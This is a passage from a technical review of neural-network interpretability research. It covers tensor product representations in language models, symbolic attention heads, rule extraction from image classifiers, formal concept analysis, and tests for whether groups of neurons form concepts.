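2. Decide which fillers and roles each input contains.
3. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula comes as close as possible to the recorded vectors.
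4. On new inputs, give the rest of the network the formula's vector in place of its own, and count how often the output is still completely right.

The first test case was a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of the network compresses the list into a single vector of 64 numbers, and the other half writes the reversed list from that vector. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies, all of which were 100% accurate on new lists. They then tried five ways of assigning roles:

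| Role scheme | Role of M in Q M Z C | Number of roles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Second | 6 | Poor |
| Right-to-left | Third from the end | 6 | Nearly as good as bidirectional |
| Bidirectional | Second, and third from the end | 21 | At least 99.98% in all ten copies |
| Neighbours | Between Q and Z | 729 | Worse than bidirectional |
| No positions | Present | 1 | Poor |

Differences in the number of parameters cannot explain these results, even though a formula with more parameters usually fits better. The neighbour scheme had by far the most roles but fit worse than the bidirectional one, and the two six-role schemes differed greatly in how well they fit.

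The bidirectional scheme also worked for three other network designs and for two other tasks, copying a list and interleaving its two ends. The lowest average accuracy across the twelve combinations was 97.3%. When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which makes their original order irrelevant, the scheme with no positions also did reasonably well. The networks apparently rely on order much less when the task doesn't depend on it.

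However, a richer scheme can reproduce a simpler one. If the fitted formula has the same vector for "second, and third from the end" as for "second, and fourth from the end", the bidirectional scheme becomes the left-to-right one. Its success therefore shows that 21 roles are enough to describe the network, but the network may not distinguish all 21. The reversal network may store mostly right-to-left positions, since these did nearly as well on their own. McCoy and colleagues accept this limitation because they wanted to find out whether any tensor product representation fits. They also note that the main rival schemes for binding vectors are special cases of their formula, so a good fit doesn't show which scheme the network uses.

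### Full stops in seven language models

Language models are harder to study this way because each layer produces one vector per token rather than a single vector for the sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector at the full stop would summarise the sentence, because it is the first that can draw on every word. They tested seven downloadable models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, on lists of nouns, on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", and on sentences with more varied grammar.

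To check the guess, they trained a separate network to write out the whole sentence from the full stop's vector. It was always right for the simple sentences, typically over 85% accurate for the lists, and typically over 50% accurate for the varied sentences, where a single wrong word counted as failure. When they gave this network vectors from the formula instead, accuracy stayed perfect for the simple sentences and about the same for the lists. For the varied sentences it often rose, for example from 71% to 96% at the middle layer of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b.

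McCoy and colleagues infer that the model's own vectors have the structure in a noisy form, which the formula cleans up. This is plausible because the reading network was trained only on the model's vectors. But the formula starts from the correct words in the correct positions, so it can restore details that the model had blurred or lost. The 96% is therefore weak evidence of how much of the sentence the model itself retains.

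For the varied sentences, roles based on counting words from both ends fit much better than the grammatical positions a linguist might expect, such as "adjective of the subject". The task might have favoured word order, since the reading network had to write out a string of words. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained new reading networks to produce the sentence's grammatical tree, and word order still fit better. A full stop seems to store a sentence mainly as a numbered list of words, which is a symbolic structure but a much simpler one than the trees linguists use.

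A separately trained network extracted the information from the vectors, as the mapping networks did in the train study, so the language model itself may not use that information.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

In the next experiment, GPT-OSS read the text itself. It solved short arithmetic problems, chose the conclusion of a syllogism, predicted the output of a few lines of Python, rewrote sentences in the passive voice or the present tense, and turned statements into questions. It was 76% accurate on the syllogisms and at least 94% accurate on the other five tasks.

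For each task, McCoy and colleagues fitted one formula for every layer. They then replaced the model's vectors for the problem in all 25 layers with vectors from the formulas, leaving only its original vectors for the fixed instructions and worked examples. With the best role scheme, the model's average accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal on every task, and the largest gap was in arithmetic.

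That scheme assumes that each token's vector holds the token itself and everything before it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "poet" contains all five words, and the role of "spy" in that vector combines its own position, "subject noun", with the position of "poet", "object noun". Schemes in which each vector holds only its own token did worse. Schemes that only count words also did worse, although they came close on the three grammar tasks.

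The researchers designed these roles by hand, and the roles already contain a partial parse of each problem. In arithmetic, a number's role records whether it is negative and which operators came before it. In the Python task, a letter's role records which list it belongs to and where. The formula's success is good evidence that the model's vectors reflect such a parse, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at one. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that networks actually multiply filler vectors by role vectors.

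### Moving an adjective

If a vector is a sum of bound pairs, it should be possible to replace one pair by subtracting it and adding another. McCoy and colleagues tried this with sentences such as "The economists stopped the polite tourists". They subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" modifying the object and added its vector for "polite" modifying the subject. GPT-OSS then answered as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

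Across 31 types of edit, with 100 attempts at each, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. Some examples:

| Edit | Intended answer |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
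| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

The edits are stronger evidence than the fit because they change one part of the structure and leave the rest alone. A formula that only reproduced whole sentences would not show how to make such a change.

The adjective might still have moved by word position rather than by grammar. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared two edits that both move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth. The first changes "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" so that "popular" describes the librarian, who is the object. The second makes the same change to "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", where the librarian is part of a phrase describing the object. If only word position mattered, the two edits would be interchangeable.

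With prepositional phrases like these, the right edit worked at least 94% of the time and the wrong one at most 7%. With relative clauses, the wrong edit worked up to 61% of the time. GPT-OSS apparently uses grammatical positions, but sometimes word order is enough to produce the same answer.

In these experiments, the researchers edited the vector of every token that should contain the changed word. When they edited only the word's own vector, replacing a word worked almost as well, but moving a word to a new position worked much less well. GPT-OSS therefore stores a word's identity mostly in that word's own vector and spreads information about structure over several tokens.

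### Combinations the formula has never met

Neither the fit nor the edits show whether the network represents roles and fillers separately. The formula could fit an unrelated vector to each pair of role and filler, such as one for "C in third place" and another for "C in fourth place". It would then describe a network with thousands of separate concepts and no systematic way of combining them, which is the kind of network Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

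McCoy and colleagues therefore left some letter-position pairs out of the data used to fit the formula. For example, no list had C in third place, although some had C elsewhere and some had other letters in third place. If the network binds letters to positions in a regular way, the formula fitted to those lists should also work for the missing pair.

The baseline for judging the results is the best accuracy one could expect without regular binding. Suppose the test list is A M C D Q W, and the examples used to fit the formula never had A first, C third or D fourth. The formula can place M, Q and W, which leaves three letters for three places. Those letters can go in 3! = 6 orders, so a guess is right one time in six. With n unseen letter-position pairs, the baseline is 1/n!, which falls to about 4% for n = 4.

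The formula clearly beat this baseline in almost every case, including for full stops in all seven language models and for five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. One exception among the small networks was a standard Transformer (the design behind most language models) trained to interleave letters. The formula also did no better than the baseline in the first layer of some language models.

The other exception was arithmetic, which scored 43% in a preliminary test with two unseen pairs, below the baseline of 50%. This is possibly because the vectors already contain partial results. Feucht and colleagues found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that represent a sum as an angle on a circle, and this angle is not simply one contribution from each number added together.

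To help the method generalise, McCoy and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the formula to use fewer dimensions, so that pairs have to share more. In preliminary tests on three language models, accuracy with five unseen pairs was zero without the penalty and 86–90% with it. A control experiment makes it unlikely that the penalty creates the regularity it is supposed to detect. The researchers built one network that really uses tensor products and another that has a random, unrelated vector for every pair. The formula fitted both networks well on familiar pairs, but on unseen pairs it succeeded with the first and failed completely with the second. The control also confirms that a good fit on familiar pairs is no evidence of systematic binding.

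### Systematic vectors without systematic behaviour

The withheld pairs were new to the formula but not to the networks, so the experiment tests whether familiar combinations follow a regular pattern, not whether the networks can handle new ones. Other researchers have often found that networks fail on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues cite work by Kim and Linzen, whose networks often made mistakes with "hedgehog" as the object of a sentence if it had appeared only as the subject in training.

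Training may produce regular vectors only for the combinations that occur in the training data. For example, word2vec, an early method for representing words, stores a separate vector for each word. Researchers reported that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen". If "queen" had never appeared in the training text, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place, even if the other vectors were regular.

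Fodor and Pylyshyn asked why someone who can have one thought can always have the related one. A symbol system guarantees this by construction. In a network, it seems to depend on training, so it isn't guaranteed even if the resulting vectors look the same. McCoy and colleagues argue that networks approximate symbol systems but aren't quite the same, and cite as evidence that their edits worked 90.3% of the time rather than always.

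McCoy and colleagues also used tasks that a short symbolic program could do perfectly. Much of ordinary language is only partly regular, so a formula with a fixed list of roles may fit it less well. An earlier version of DISCOVER learned its own roles, which would help with tasks that nobody knows how to parse in advance, but McCoy's team did not use it here.

### Squares and pieces

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) provide independent evidence in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. They studied OthelloGPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from 20 million game records. Its training included no explicit description of the board, but earlier researchers found that they could read the state of each square from the network's vectors. They used 192 separate directions, one for each of the 64 squares in each of three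 states (own piece, opponent's piece or empty).

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg replaced these with a tensor product, in which squares are roles and states are fillers. It was also 99% accurate, used 58% as many parameters, and let them calculate the 192 directions. The vectors for the squares formed a curved surface on which the board's rows and columns were visible. When they edited the state of a square, the network's predicted moves changed to match the new board with almost no errors.

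Edits with the original directions worked about as well, so the editing results don't support the tensor product over those directions. Two directions per square, or 128 in all, are always enough to distinguish three states, so part of the saving is automatic. Sharing between squares reduced the total to 104, which is a modest compression. The orderly arrangement of the squares is probably better evidence that the network represents them as positions on a board. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) argues more broadly that filler-role structure explains why several existing methods of reading networks succeed.

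### Variables for arbitrary words

The work above concerns how networks store structures, while Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the steps by which a model uses them. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third. For instance, after "cup tree cup" and "sky pen sky", "hat road" should continue with "hat". This pattern is ABA, and other problems used ABB. The words were random, so the model could not rely on which words usually go together. The model answered correctly 95% of the time.

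The mechanism they found uses attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of each layer. It has three stages:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" detect which earlier word the third word of an example repeats, and mark it as an A or a B.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the marks in the two examples to predict whether an A or a B comes next.
3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" look up which word is the A or the B in the unfinished example, and output it.

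The last stage resembles what a computer program does when it looks up the value of a variable.

To find the early heads, Yang and colleagues compared prompts such as "cup tree cup" (ABA) and "tree cup cup" (ABB). The third word is "cup" in both, but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they copied a head's output at that word from one prompt to the other, the model's answer shifted towards the other pattern. The word was the same in both prompts, so the head's output must have carried some other information. Removing the heads that scored highest in such tests quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had a similar effect only when nearly all the heads were gone.

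The variables were not perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues describe the model as approximating symbol processing. They studied only one model and two very simple patterns.

In a follow-up paper, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of puzzle. They calculated the average difference between a network's vectors for ABA and ABB examples, added it to new prompts, and counted how often this changed the network's answer to the one the other pattern requires. A high rate means the network represents the pattern in a way that works for any words.

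The flip rate depended mainly on how varied the training data was. With a vocabulary of 100 words, it rose from 5% with two patterns to 95% with ten. With two patterns, it was close to 100% when the vocabulary had 500 words or more. In another test, Li and Webb trained networks on data in which some words appeared only as A and others only as B. When this was true of every word, the flip rate was near zero, but the networks still solved new puzzles of the same kind almost perfectly because they had learned which words go where. With a small vocabulary, such networks failed when the words swapped places. Correct answers on familiar data therefore don't prove that a network has anything like a variable.

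The design of the network mattered much less. Even a plain network without attention reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. But the small networks reproduced only part of what Yang and colleagues found. They developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds of head, and they applied the pattern by a different method, so two networks can both contain variables and use them differently.

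### What this means for communities

The edits in GPT-OSS change every number in a vector by a precise amount, as does an edit in the small example above. If "birds" has the vector (2, 5), turning "cats chase dogs" into "birds chase dogs" means adding (1, 1, 3, 3) to (4, −2, 3, 1), which changes all four numbers. No subset of them represents only the subject. If a network's neurons worked like this, a search for the group of neurons that represents "cats" would fail, and ablating any group would damage every noun in every position.

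Neurons need not work like this, however. Suppose the role vectors were (1, 0) for subject and (0, 1) for object. "Cats chase dogs" would then be (1, 3, 2, 1), with the subject in the first and third numbers and the object in the other two. An algorithm might well identify each pair as a community. But each community would represent a role rather than an animal, and only the pattern of activations inside it would show which animal filled that role. Most of the methods in earlier sections name a community by the inputs that activate it, so they would miss this pattern.

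McCoy and colleagues did not test which of these cases is closer to the truth. Their formula allows information to be spread over the whole vector, but they never checked whether changing a few numbers would have been enough. In GPT-OSS, they edited the model's internal state between layers, not the activations of its MLP neurons. A single neuron can add a vector that changes every number in that state, so a small community of neurons could in principle make such an edit. In the small networks without attention or recurrence, however, they edited the activations of 64 hidden neurons, and the edits worked almost perfectly there too.

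The mechanism that Yang and colleagues found poses a different problem because it consists of attention heads. A search of a graph of MLP neurons, like the one Shilov and colleagues built, could find neurons that help to output "hat", but no search algorithm could find the heads that identified "hat" as the A, because the graph doesn't include them.

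## Can a network's decisions be rewritten as rules over recovered concepts?

Researchers can write rules that give nearly the same answers as an image classifier when it has two or three classes, but the match gets much worse with more classes. Most of these rules cover only the network's last step and don't explain how the earlier layers produce its inputs. Even a perfect match would not show that the network reaches its answers the way the rules describe.

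De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite explained their networks for classifying trains with rules that people had written in advance. Lee and colleagues recount that Ferreira and colleagues later learned the rules from concepts they detected in a network. Some other researchers start from a network's neurons and name them afterwards, while others use only the network's inputs and outputs.

### Fitting rules to a network

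Rule extraction is much older than today's networks. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN fitted a decision tree to a network's answers without using the network's hidden neurons. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. TREPAN could generate new inputs and run them through the network, so it had as many examples as it needed.

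*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) cites a 1995 survey that calls rule-extraction methods "pedagogical" if they use only the network's inputs and outputs, and "decompositional" if they extract rules from parts of the network. *NN2Rules* (2022) is decompositional. It works forward through the layers and builds each neuron's rules by using AND to join the rules of the neurons that feed into it. If 20 neurons with two rules each feed into one neuron, there are more than a million combinations, although many of them may be impossible.

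The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules give the same answer as the network. Accuracy instead compares the rules' answers with the correct ones, so rules that matched all of a network's answers, including its mistakes, would have perfect fidelity but imperfect accuracy.

Short rules can match a network's decisions closely when the data comes in tables. In one test, *Bern2Edge* (2026) extracted rules that averaged 1.86 conditions each and agreed with the network 91.8% of the time. But those conditions refer to the table's named columns. Images have no such columns, so a readable rule needs concepts from inside the network.

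### Rules over convolutional filters

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta build such rules in four steps:

1. They run the training images through a classifier and measure the overall strength of each filter's activation map in the last convolutional layer.
2. They set a threshold for each filter at 0.6 times its mean strength plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the threshold is 9.5. The filter counts as active on an image if its strength is above this, and as inactive otherwise.
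3. A program called FOLD-SE-M learns an ordered list of rules from the resulting table of ones and zeros. The rules can have exceptions, as in "birds fly unless they are penguins".
4. They name each filter in the rules by comparing its active regions with objects that people have marked in images.

One rule might classify an image as a bathroom if it contains a bathtub and no bed, unless a listed exception applies. The program tries the rules in order and stops at the first one that fits.

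In *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Padalkar and Gupta (2023) use groups of filters instead. For each filter, they take the ten images that activate it most and find other filters with similar activation maps on those images. They then average the activation strengths across the group. Each filter has its own group and can also belong to others.

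The table gives the accuracy and fidelity of the grouped rules. The networks' own accuracies come from Padalkar and colleagues' results for the same design and tasks.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Rules, single filters | Rules, grouped filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom or bedroom | 97% | 93% | 93% | 12 | 7 |
| The same plus kitchen | 94% | 86% | 87% | 21 | 15 |
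| Five kinds of room | 85% | 65% | 68% | 52 | 34 |
| Ten kinds of room | 70% | 30% | 33% | 32 | 73 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 76% | 76% | 134 | 98 |

Grouping shortened the rule sets in every task except the one with ten rooms. There, the single-filter method found no usable rules in two of five runs, which lowered its average. The baseline used single filters rather than random groups, so some of the improvement may come simply from averaging several filters.

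Padalkar and Gupta attribute the fall in fidelity to the step that turns activations into ones and zeros. This step removes differences in activation strength that the network can use, such as the difference between 9.6 and 30. With more classes, the rules need more filters and lose more of this information.

A fidelity of 93% also overstates how well the rules explain the network's mistakes. In 200 pictures of bathrooms and bedrooms, the network would make about 6 mistakes and the rules 14, and the two would disagree on 14 pictures. With only two classes, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so they must share (6 + 14 − 14)/2 = 3 mistakes. The rules therefore reproduce only about half of the network's mistakes and add about 11 of their own. If the network mistook a particular bedroom for a bathroom, there is only about an even chance that the rules make the same mistake and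 could help explain it. These estimates are rough because the published figures are rounded.

The names are less certain than the rules. The naming score is called intersection over union, but it divides the shared area by the filter's active area alone. The lamp filter from the Network Dissection example would score 1,000/5,000 = 0.2 instead of 0.083. The score favours large objects such as beds and walls because it doesn't penalise a filter for missing parts of an object.

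Padalkar and colleagues checked the names by hand and counted a name as correct if at least one object in it was visible in the active region. Names with more objects were marked correct more often, but they are also vaguer.

### Training a network to suit the rules

One way to get shorter rules is to retrain the network so that only a few filters respond strongly to each class. When Padalkar and colleagues did this, the average number of conditions in a rule set fell from 120 to 36 across seven tasks, and fidelity rose from 78% to 80%. But these rules describe the retrained network, which may work differently from the original.

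In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) replaced the last layer of an image-classifying Transformer with 128 new neurons. They trained the network so that these neurons were nearly always fully on or off, few were on at once, and images of the same class produced similar patterns. Rules over these neurons classified images with 98% accuracy on average, compared with 93% for an ordinary version of the same Transformer. The ordinary version did not have this training, so the rules may not be the reason for the gain.

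For bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens, three rules were enough for 99% accuracy:

1. If the "bed" neuron is on, it is a bedroom.
2. Otherwise, if the "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" neuron is off, it is a bathroom.
3. Otherwise, if the second "refrigerator" neuron is on, it is a kitchen.

The second rule makes sense only because the first has already excluded bedrooms. Padalkar and Gupta found that the "bed" neuron consistently responded to beds, but the other two responded to a mixture of things, so their names could be misleading.

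These short rules explain very little. The rule sets had five rules for five kinds of room, ten for ten kinds, and 43 for 43 kinds of traffic sign. Training had pushed images of each class towards their own pattern of neurons, so the network had done most of the classification before the rules applied. A rule that amounts to "it is a bedroom if the bedroom neuron is on" does not explain how the network recognises bedrooms.

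Fidelity also can't be measured for this system, because the rules are its final layer and there is no separate answer for them to match. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, similarly put a decision tree on top of convolutional layers. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, in *Symbols and Neurons*, complain that the literature mixes hybrid designs like these with attempts to extract rules from existing networks. A hybrid can be a good choice for a new system, but it doesn't explain a network already in use.

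### Active but not needed

A rule learner that is given only which filters are active may build rules from filters that have little effect on the network's decisions. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how often this could happen in four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

In the last layer, the score for a class is a weighted sum of features plus a constant. For each image, the method adds these features one at a time, starting with the one that contributes most to the predicted class, until that class has the highest score. The features added by then are called "selected". Each feature also has a threshold for each class, and it counts as active when its value is above that threshold (or below it, for negative activations).

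One to seven features were typically enough, depending on the network. Many others were often active but seldom selected. One feature was active in 78.1% of the images that a Transformer assigned to a certain class, but selected in only 10.0% of them. A rule based on this feature could have high fidelity for the class even though the network could usually reach its answer without it. Features that were not selected may still contribute to the score.

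Geng and colleagues blurred parts of the image until a feature was no longer active, to find out what it responds to. This is a better basis for naming the feature than its overlap with a marked object, because it tests whether the blurred part is needed to activate the feature. But the blurred boxes often include background, and the researchers still had to look at many of them and decide what they had in common.

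In a study of 465 people, those who saw these explanations learned to predict a classifier's answers on new images better than those who saw explanations from two older methods. The difference was statistically significant in two of three tasks, one of which was telling huskies from wolves.

The method starts from the last layer, so it doesn't explain how earlier layers compute the features. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) can build rules from any chosen layer and tried this on a Transformer that judges the sentiment of text. Connecting the rules for several layers is harder. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) approximated several layers of an image classifier with logic programs and lost more information as it chained the programs together. If three programs were each right 90% of the time, independently, all three would be right only 73% of the time.

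### A lattice of formal concepts

Formal concept analysis is a branch of mathematics that derives a hierarchy of concepts from a table of objects and their attributes. Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, apply it to the last hidden layer of a classifier. The objects can be classes, and a class has a neuron as an attribute if the weight from that neuron to the class's output is positive. Here is an invented example with four classes and three neurons:

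| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | × | × | |
| Banana | | × | |
| Cherry | × | | × |
| Plum | × | | × |

For a set of objects A, let A′ be the set of all attributes that they share. For a set of attributes B, let B′ be the set of all objects that have every one of them. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) for which

A′ = B and B′ = A.

Apple and cherry, for example, share only neuron 1. But plum has neuron 1 too, so apple and cherry do not form a concept until one adds plum. The table contains six formal concepts:

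| Fruits | Shared neurons |
|---|---|
| Apple, banana, cherry, plum | None |
| Apple, cherry, plum | 1 |
| Apple, banana | 2 |
| Cherry, plum | 1, 3 |
| Apple | 1, 2 |
| None | 1, 2, 3 |

Ordering the concepts by which sets of fruits contain which others gives the lattice. "Cherry, plum" lies below "apple, cherry, plum", and "apple" lies below both that concept and "apple, banana". One can also read implications from the lattice. Every fruit with neuron 3 has neuron 1, so "3 implies 1" has a confidence of 1. Two of the three fruits with neuron 1 have neuron 3, so "1 implies 3" has a confidence of 0.67.

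No concept in this lattice separates cherries from plums. Hirth and Hanika found the same problem in real networks. They trained five classifiers, each with 16 neurons in its last hidden layer, on Fruits-360, a collection of about 90,000 images of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetable. In one network, a type of cherry and a plum had identical rows, and in another, two types of apple did. Such a table can therefore show which classes a symbolic description would not distinguish.

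The full lattices are far too large to read, with between 5,200 and 6,573 formal concepts even without attributes for negative weights. Hirth and Hanika treat the size of a lattice as an upper limit on the number of concepts a network has learned. But a formal concept is only a pattern in the table and doesn't have to affect what the network does, as a concept in the usual sense must. A table of 131 classes and 16 neurons filled in by coin tosses would contain about 6,400 formal concepts on average, so the size of these lattices is no evidence that the networks learned any structure.

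The table keeps most of the information needed to classify fruit. Decision trees that used only whether each neuron was above or below zero agreed with the five networks 88% to 99% of the time. Zero was a natural threshold because the networks used the tanh activation function, which gives both positive and negative values.

Many networks instead use a function that turns negative totals into zero, and their activations have no such dividing line. For one ImageNet classifier of this kind, Hirth and Hanika compared each image's activations with the weights for each class and chose the closest class. Their choice matched the network's 97% of the time when they used the exact numbers, but almost never when they used only ones and zeros.

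Like Concept Induction, the method needs background knowledge to describe neurons in words. Hirth and Hanika described each fruit by its shape, colour and biological classification, then searched for descriptions that matched groups of neurons. They found that neuron 13 is at or below zero for fruits that are not brown, orange, stained or star-shaped. They also found that if neurons 9, 13 and 14 are all at or below zero, the fruit is orange, but with a confidence of only about 0.54.

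So the second rule is wrong in about 46% of the cases where it applies. It could still be informative. If only 10% of fruits were orange, a fruit would be more than five times as likely to be orange when the rule applies. But the rule is a poor premise for further reasoning. If a conclusion depended on two such rules and their errors were independent, both would hold only 29% of the time.

### Interactions between parts of an input

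Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, examined a method whose symbols are combinations of input parts rather than neurons. Each combination has an effect only when its parts occur together. For instance, "green hand" means a beginner, which neither word means on its own.

Let v(T) be the network's score when only the parts in T are visible and neutral values replace the rest. Ren and colleagues define the effect of a combination S as

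I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of parts in S. Suppose a network's score for "beginner" is 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible, and 2 with both. Then

I(green, hand) = 2 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 1.7.

The effects of all the combinations always add up to the full score, here 0 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 1.7 = 2. This is true of any function, even a table of random numbers, so it isn't evidence that a network has learned concepts. Li and Zhang recognise this, so they look for evidence by checking whether the effects are sparse and whether they recur.

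In networks trained on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes, only about 20 to 80 combinations of each input's parts had an effect more than 5% as large as the strongest effect, whereas ten parts can form 1,024 combinations. *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (2023) also reports that most effects are close to zero.

The same strong combinations also recurred across inputs and networks. For a given class, a list of 30 to 100 combinations usually covered 60–80% or more of the strong ones in each input. In a network that recognises motorbikes, the combination of light, front wheel and middle frame raised the score in all five examples shown. When Li and Zhang compared two networks trained on the same task, 50–95% of the strong combinations in one were also strong in the other. For random sets of combinations, the figure was usually below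 5%.

The combinations recurred less when the researchers trained networks on wrong labels or noisy inputs. When colour alone was enough to tell birds from backgrounds, the networks relied less on combinations of image parts. One would expect both results if the effects reflect what a network has learned.

But the formula uses only inputs and outputs. Two networks that give the same scores on every partly hidden input have the same interactions, even if they have no neurons in common. A strong interaction between "green" and "hand" therefore doesn't identify a part of the network that represents "beginner" and that a researcher could switch off. Li and Zhang conclude that it is still hard to call these interactions an essential explanation of a network.

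The symbols also depend on the choice of parts, because they can only be combinations of parts that someone has chosen in advance. Computing every effect takes 2ⁿ runs of the network for n parts, which is 1,024 runs for ten parts and over a million for twenty. The researchers therefore divided each motorbike, a cloud of about 2,500 points, into roughly ten parts, such as the wheels and seat.

### The same answers from a different computation

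A neuron can add up three inputs, A, B and C, and become active if the total is above 1.5. If every input is either 0 or 1, three rules describe the neuron with 100% fidelity: it is active if A and B are on, if A and C are on, or if B and C are on. However, nothing in the neuron represents any of these pairs.

The rules and the neuron can disagree when the inputs take other values. With inputs of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, the total is 1.6 and the neuron is active. If an input counts as "on" above 0.5, only the third is on, so the rules wrongly predict that the neuron is inactive. Rules that match a network on familiar images can fail in the same way on unusual ones.

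The example also shows why readability and fidelity conflict. A neuron that fires when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are active still just adds its inputs and compares the sum with a threshold, but describing it with AND and OR takes 184,756 rules. Keeping only the 20 most useful rules would make the description readable but often wrong. A richer vocabulary helps, as in TREPAN's trees, which could use conditions such as "at least 10 of these 20" directly, but no vocabulary will suit every computation.

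Long rule sets are also hard for people to use. Sawant and Krejčí write that understanding falls dramatically as the number of conditions grows. Padalkar and colleagues point out that length matters less to someone checking the prediction for a single image, because a program can print just the steps that led to it. This doesn't help people understand the network as a whole.

Zhang and Sheng cite research on "Rashomon sets", groups of models that perform about equally well but may differ greatly in structure. A rule set and a network can both belong to such a group, so agreement between them cannot show that they work the same way.

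Interventions can provide better evidence. If a rule classifies an image as a bathroom because it contains a bathtub, then switching off the network's "bathtub" filters should change its answer on that image. If the network also relies on tiles and mirrors, its answer may stay the same. The rule would then accurately predict which images the network classifies as bathrooms, but not what would happen if someone removed the bathtub.

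## When is a community of neurons not a concept?

A community of neurons is not a concept if its members only happen to be active together, or if the network does not use what they respond to. Researchers cannot rule out either possibility from a graph of neurons alone, so they have to change the inputs or the network and observe the effects.

### What else a community can be

Neurons for sea and sand, like those for beds and night tables, may be grouped into one community only because photographs often show both, even if no later part of the network treats beaches as one kind of place.

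A community can also contain successive steps of one computation. For example, the "Texas" and "say a capital" groups that Arora and colleagues found would influence the same answers in a graph of many questions about the capital of Texas, so an algorithm could easily merge them. The merged group would do part of a calculation, but no single idea would describe it. Shilov and colleagues expect some of their communities in Llama-3.1-8B to be sequences of steps, but have not yet worked out which.

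Other communities reflect a set phrase. Six neurons in the same model complete the phrase "each other". After "farmers often come together to help", the model gives "each" a probability of 0.81, but without these neurons its top prediction is "their". The neurons promote "each" only as part of that phrase. They may amount to a concept of the phrase, but there is no reason to name them "mutual help", since people can describe mutual help in many other words.

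The neurons in a community may also be partly redundant copies of one signal, like the six neurons that make the model predict a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them made almost no difference. Such a group can represent something, but its neurons are not parts of a concept the way wheels and windows are parts of a car.

### Why co-occurrence cannot separate them

Suppose that two neurons are each active on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and that both are active on 90. Their correlation is

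(0.09 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.89.

The neurons could produce exactly these counts in any of the four cases, or if they really did share a concept. A larger sample of the same kind would only make the 0.89 more precise. Counting how often two neurons influence the same predictions has the same limitation. But the cases differ in what should happen when a researcher changes something:

| What the two neurons are | Change | Expected result |
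|---|---|---|
| Detectors of sea and sand | Edit the sand out of the photographs | One neuron goes silent and the other stays active |
| Successive steps | Switch off the earlier neuron | The later neuron goes silent |
| A habit of wording | Rephrase the text without changing its meaning | Both go silent |
| Copies of one signal | Switch off either neuron | The other stays active and the output hardly changes |
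| Carriers of a shared concept | Vary everything except the shared property | Both stay active |

A community should pass five tests before anyone calls it a concept. It should respond to a whole class of new inputs and to little else. It should also reappear with other data and in other training runs, affect what the network does, play the same role in new combinations, and be capable of error.

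### The whole class and little else

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) distinguishes between the ability to tell two things apart and the ability to identify them. Identifying horses means giving the same response to all horses, however different they look, but not to mules or donkeys. A community of neurons that responds to only some horses, or to donkeys as well, does not pick out the category "horse".

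In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues applied this test to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2. They took 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's measure. For each neuron, they had another model list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put them into sentences. They also collected passages that activated the neuron and checked whether these fit the description.

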